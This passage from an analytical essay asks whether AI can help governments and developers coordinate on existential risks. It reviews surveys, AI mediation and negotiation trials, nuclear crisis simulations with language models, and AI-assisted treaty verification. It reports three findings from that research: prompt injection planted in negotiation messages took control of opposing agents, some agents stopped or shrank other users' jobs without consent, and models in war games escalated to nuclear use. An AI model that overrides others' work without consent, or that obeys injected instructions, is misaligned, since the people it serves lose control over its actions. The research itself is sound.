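The respondents thought institutions were better at recognising dangers than at acting on them, as one would expect if the governance claim were right. But the difference is large only for climate change and weapons. For pandemics and AI, they rated institutions almost as poorly at recognising dangers as at acting on them, which suggests that they saw gaps in knowledge as well.

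The United Nations says respondents overwhelmingly favoured joint action by governments and broader coalitions. The barriers it highlights are failures to set priorities, build consensus and hold anyone accountable, along with mistrust and gaps in information. Most of these are problems of governance, but the gaps in information may be a problem of capability.

The survey's design partly explains this result. According to its questionnaire, the survey was meant to collect opinions on global risks and on the multilateral system's capacity to manage them. A respondent who thought the main obstacle was the lack of a universal vaccine would have had little opportunity to say so when rating institutions. The survey also listed "climate change inaction" as a risk, rather than climate change itself, which presents the problem as a failure to act. The United Nations also has an interest in a finding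 that the world needs more international cooperation.

Experts may reasonably name the obstacle they know best, such as failed negotiations for a diplomat or failed vaccines for a virologist. Surveying more of them wouldn't solve this problem. If 900 of 1,000 diplomats blamed mistrust, that would be good evidence of what diplomats believe, but not of how much more trust would improve safety. Surveys are more useful for measuring political will, because researchers can ask decision makers directly about two parts of Post and colleagues' definition: a shared understanding of the problem and belief in a solution.

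### Counting arguments about AI

The UN survey included AI among the risks, so its ratings don't show whether respondents expected AI to reduce the others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. The study used several AI models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

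The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story.

| Argument | Times made | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Technology grows faster than humanity's ability to control it | 11 | 10 |
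| Concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control | 7 | 7 |
| Superintelligent AI solves existential threats | 6 | 5 |

The hope that AI would protect humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change came up about half as often as the fear that technology would outrun human control. This difference is weak evidence of how common either view is among experts, because one host chose the guests and the questions. How often a view came up is also no evidence that it is right.

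Koçak and colleagues compared speakers' optimistic and pessimistic arguments and traced about 40% of the basic disagreements to beliefs about cause and effect, 26% to forecasts, and only 11% to values. Both sides generally wanted humanity to survive, so better evidence could in principle change some minds.

In the study's summary, the argument that AI would solve existential threats is that humanity faces several threats, advanced AI can identify and neutralise them, and AI is therefore more likely to save humanity than destroy it. The summary leaves out how a solution would be put into effect, a causal step on which the argument depends. For nuclear weapons, somebody would have to persuade governments to accept the solution, or the AI would have to act without their consent.

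## AI tested on coordination itself

The best argument against treating existential security as a problem of governance rather than of intelligence is that intelligence can improve governance itself. AI might help with persuasion, for example. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly on paid volunteers or on AI systems bargaining with each other.

### What the tools are meant to do

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that AI could help rivals coordinate. A forecasting system with a strong record, trusted by rival governments, could bring their expectations closer together, which would weaken one of Fearon's causes of war. Negotiation tools could examine far more possible deals than diplomats can, and could process secret information without revealing it. AI could also monitor compliance with treaties, or serve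 as an arms inspector that doesn't leak what it sees. With what Forethought calls structured transparency, a monitoring system could confirm that nobody was building a terrible weapon while keeping everything else it had recorded private.

Secret processing would protect an honest country from having its minimum exploited, but each country could still gain by exaggerating. Suppose two countries are dividing $100 and each would accept as little as $30. Each enters its minimum into a system that keeps it secret and picks the midpoint of the possible deals. If both are honest, each gets $50. If one enters $50 instead of $30, it gets $60. If both enter $55, the system finds no possible deal.

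An inspector that both sides trusted would address the commitment problem more directly. Forethought suggests that AI could also enforce parts of a treaty if it were robust enough.

Forethought concedes that such tools could do harm. A clique could use them to gain power and keep it. Tools that let a government commit to keeping its promises also let it commit to carrying out threats, which might start a race to extort. Humanity could also lock in decisions before it was wise enough to make them.

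Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people can speed up helpful tools without anyone's permission, whereas delaying dangerous ones may require consensus. Even a few months could matter if a protective tool then arrived before the danger. They suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up such tools. The argument works well for a forecasting tool, which one government can use alone. It works less well for a treaty inspector, because at least two governments have to let it in, even if one group can build it.

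### Mediators

The best-known trial of AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group might endorse. Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in 2024. One language model drafts statements from the members' written opinions, and a second predicts how much each member will like them. The members then criticise the result, and the system revises it.

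*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people in Britain took part, and that views within groups converged more than in discussions without the mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements. That is a modest advantage over the human mediators, and it concerns only the wording of a statement.

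*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the system's developers, defines "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. Knowing exactly where they disagree could make a later vote or negotiation easier, but finding common ground doesn't commit anyone in the group to act.

Later projects try to involve more people or prepare them better. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants in AI-mediated discussions still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a trial in which some people reflected on their views with an AI system before meeting in groups of three. In 53% of the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting,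 no members had opposing views, so they had little to resolve.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation on people who had a reason to be angry. In 164 online disputes, a person played the seller of a basketball jersey and an AI system played a buyer who wanted a refund. Each had posted a bad review of the other. Both could gain by trading concessions, because they cared about different things. Given the average seller's priorities, if the seller gave a full refund but won on everything else, the deal would be worth 57 points out of 100 to the buyer and 61 to the seller. If either walked away, both got nothing.

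| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. If AI mediation does reduce failures from 54% to 47%, researchers would need about 800 disputes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it. The AI mediator had clearer effects on the conversation. Sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after its messages, and it suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. But those humans were online workers, and professional mediators would be a tougher comparison.

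### Agents that bargain and share

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for the agents, and every agent then negotiated with every other. In one scenario the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In others, such as a job offer, both sides could gain by trading concessions. All the agents used the same small language model, so only their instructions differed.

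Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals, and so did better overall in the scenarios that allowed trades, but they got less for themselves when they reached a deal. Prompt injection (planting instructions in a message so that the other side's model obeys them) was also effective. A government would have good reason not to use an agent in arms talks if a rival could control it this way.

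Success in talks between two agents may not carry over to larger negotiations. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares nine designs in a market where demand is scarce. One design, trained only on isolated negotiations, made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same demand. Training it against rivals fixed this, but it then failed because the information it received in use didn't match what it had seen in training. A tool that works for two governments could likewise fail at a conference of nearly 200.

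Identical agents can also interfere with each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups averaged 6.0 jobs when the agents had only their shared information. When every agent in a group also received the same number, the average fell to 5.1, but when each received a different number, it rose to 7.3. The agents requested the resource about equally often in the last two cases, so the difference must have come from how their choices combined within each group. If many governments took advice from the same model, they might have similar trouble dividing up a task.

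*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about shared resources. It compares a single AI agent that serves everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each person has their own agent. The 77 scenarios include researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get their changes into a software release, and urgent patients trying to get into a fully booked clinic. In the clinic, success means seeing the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost an appointment. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested.

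| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, able to exchange messages | Separate agents after a change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible result) | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release (share of best possible result) | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic (share of successful cases) | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Larger teams did worse at sharing the computing budget, partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With some other models, agents instead stopped or shrank each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

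The rule changes were simple. For the computing budget, the experimenters added a team leader that ranked jobs by value. In the clinic, they told the agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call. In another test, agents placed group orders before reading all their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 had got wrong. The agent fulfilled the neglected request in 46% of plain reruns, and in 73% of reruns that blocked payment until it had read its messages.

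These results support part of the governance claim even for very capable AI. With the same models, better rules raised the clinic's success rate by 25 percentage points. The results also show that good rules can take little effort when somebody has the authority to impose them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team leader won't always be available when agents meet outside an experiment. Rival states have no leader either, and to use a single coordinator they would have to hand it their secrets and let it decide whose needs came first.

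### Simulated nuclear crises

In all of these trials, agreement brought benefits and neither side could destroy the other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by contrast, tested three language models as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

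In 21 games, no model chose one of the eight actions that conceded something. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of their choices. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
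| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference.

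The models often predicted each other well and escalated anyway. When both sides found each other credible, conflict tended to speed up. This fits Fearon's argument that understanding a rival doesn't by itself make a peaceful deal possible.

The games are weaker evidence about what AI would do in a real crisis. The models were competing to win with no real lives at stake, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, though developers have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently. A model playing a leader also has a different job from one advising or mediating. Still, the results count against assuming that any capable system will favour compromise.

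### Diplomats and inspectors

Diplomats already use AI, mostly to prepare. Climate talks can have more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents, which is a serious problem for a small delegation. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes how negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn in July 2025 to set priorities and find shared positions. These countries already wanted to work together, so the example doesn't show that AI could help persuade an oil exporter to give up its income.

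The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) reports that the US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise documents, and that the United Nations used a platform called Remesh to collect the views of thousands of Libyans during a peace process. It adds that no serious diplomat would bet on AI to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

Advice on a live conflict is harder to get right. IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, reported in July 2025 that all major language models gave dangerous advice about conflicts. In Sudan, the company Akord.ai built a chatbot to make information about peacemaking easier to find. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese peace talks, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) that the problem comes down to "pure power calculations" and is not technical. A chatbot that learns from past peace agreements tends to recommend approaches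 that have already failed.

Negotiators can also use AI to get more for their own side. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, one of President Putin's envoys, said that AI could draft a diplomatic agreement and then suggest changes that better reflect Russia's position. АПН, the Russian news site that reported this, did not indicate that anyone had used AI to find terms both sides could accept (*Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*, 2026). Mathen and Sharma (2025) warn in *Re-Programming Peace*, a survey of AI in peacebuilding, that powerful actors could use such tools for their own ends and so undermine trust in a peace process.

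Verification is a better example of AI at work. Inspectors for Euratom, the EU's nuclear agency, review hours of surveillance video to check that nobody diverts material from power plants. An AI tool now picks out the moments worth watching, and can cut the number of events that need a close look over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, also uses AI to review video and sort public information. But the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* says AI can't replace inspectors or recommend their conclusions.

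Both agencies can use this footage only because governments let them install cameras. In February 2026, after the American and Israeli attacks of the previous June, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". IAEA (2026) reports that the agency could still use commercial satellite images to see vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Better image analysis might identify the vehicles, but it couldn't measure the enriched uranium inside the tunnels.

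Satellites could do more if the countries they observe cooperated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that the United States and Russia open missile silos as satellites pass overhead and put unique markings on bombers and mobile launchers. AI could then help identify and count the bombers. If a country also exposed the warheads on a missile, satellite images couldn't distinguish real warheads from decoys, but they could set an upper limit on the number of warheads. Governments would still have to agree to open their silos.

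### When a rival refuses

Most of these trials and projects involved people who had agreed to take part, or software that couldn't refuse. They provide little evidence about rivals who might reject the tool, or accept its proposal and later break their word. In Vaccaro's tournament, for example, agents were scored on the terms of their deals and had no opportunity to break them afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows how much refusal matters. Suppose rivals find a deal in 50% of disputes and keep half of their deals, so 25% of disputes end in a lasting agreement. If everyone used an AI mediator that raised the chance of finding a deal to 90%, the share of disputes ending in a lasting agreement would rise to 45%. If rivals accepted the mediator in only one dispute in five, that share would be 29%. A verification tool that raised the share of kept deals from 50% to 90% would produce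 the same figures at the same rates of use.

Governments may not use a verification tool even after they have accepted it. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. Better AI could strengthen the case for demanding one, but a government would still have to risk the political consequences.

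Refusal isn't necessarily permanent. A tool could gain acceptance if it worked well in small disputes first, or if it protected secrets better than human inspectors do. This seems most promising for verification, because governments often want to know what their rivals are doing even when they don't want to compromise. But a reliable inspector's findings could also show an attacker exactly where to aim, so the tool would have to protect secrets very well.

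### Restraint among AI developers

Governments and companies now face this coordination problem over AI itself. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Nobody knows at what point a system would become catastrophically dangerous, and rivals may not trust each other to stop.

Chatham House argues that binding, enforceable international rules on many aspects of AI are "close to impossible" for now, and that the cause is not a lack of foresight. Both the United States and China see AI as a source of national power. Chatham House thinks that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty when it could regulate it at home, and that China can't accept outside access to its models' weights, the confidential numbers that make them up. Countries such as Britain are counting on AI for growth. International bodies mostly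 can't enforce rules, and their need for consensus tends to weaken their agreements.

Chatham House also compares the $527 billion that the largest computing companies were expected to invest in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to enforce its AI Act. A regulator doesn't need as much money as these companies, because it doesn't have to build the datacentres it inspects. But it does need experts and enough computing power to test the models, and Chatham House says that most regulators lack both. This part of the problem is a shortage of capability, which AI tools might help with.

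Chatham House thinks a crisis may be needed to break the deadlock, as Chernobyl led to new nuclear safety rules and the 2008 crash led to stricter banking rules. It warns that rules made in a crisis may be bad unless people prepare in advance. This path to better governance also requires a survivable disaster that is big enough to change minds.

Companies also have trouble coordinating with each other. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that leading developers have set internal triggers for stronger safeguards but have done little to plan a joint response if those safeguards fail. Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower some requirements if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without meeting them. This protects a careful company from losing its position, but it also means that one competitor with weak safeguards could lead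 others to lower their standards.

Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in particular emergencies. It could start in one country. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, pledges did little when players didn't know the threshold, and the threshold for dangerous AI is very uncertain. Mengesha also suggests a bond that a company would lose if it didn't act on its plan, and this could therefore matter more than the plan itself.

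A treaty between governments would need a way to check what developers are doing. Inspectors have measured missiles and warheads for decades, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show that an AI system is safe. Mathematical proofs could show that a datacentre ran only the declared model, but they are slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which proving one calculation by a fairly small language model took 803 seconds. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of datacentres could often make up for missing technology. They are hopeful about strong agreements if governments have significant political will.

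In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had on its own delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

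When one company pauses alone, it can delay a dangerous capability by much less than the length of the pause. Suppose a company would develop the capability three days before its nearest rival. If only that company stops for six weeks, the rival gets there first and the capability arrives just three days later than it would have. If both stop for six weeks, and nobody else is close behind, it arrives six weeks later. The rival's pause adds far more delay than the first company's, but the first company can't make the rival pause.

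A more hopeful reading is that governance is adapting. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost before any disaster forced it to, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. If other developers followed, the effect could be much larger than two or three days, and Anthropic is in a better position to ask them to because it has already paused.

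States have also begun to use their power over developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the new US arrangements as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order called only for a voluntary framework.

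These controls are good evidence that governments can act on AI faster than they acted on the ozone layer or smallpox, but much weaker evidence that rivals can restrain each other. American export controls can stop an American company from releasing a model, but they don't let the United States and China inspect each other's datacentres.
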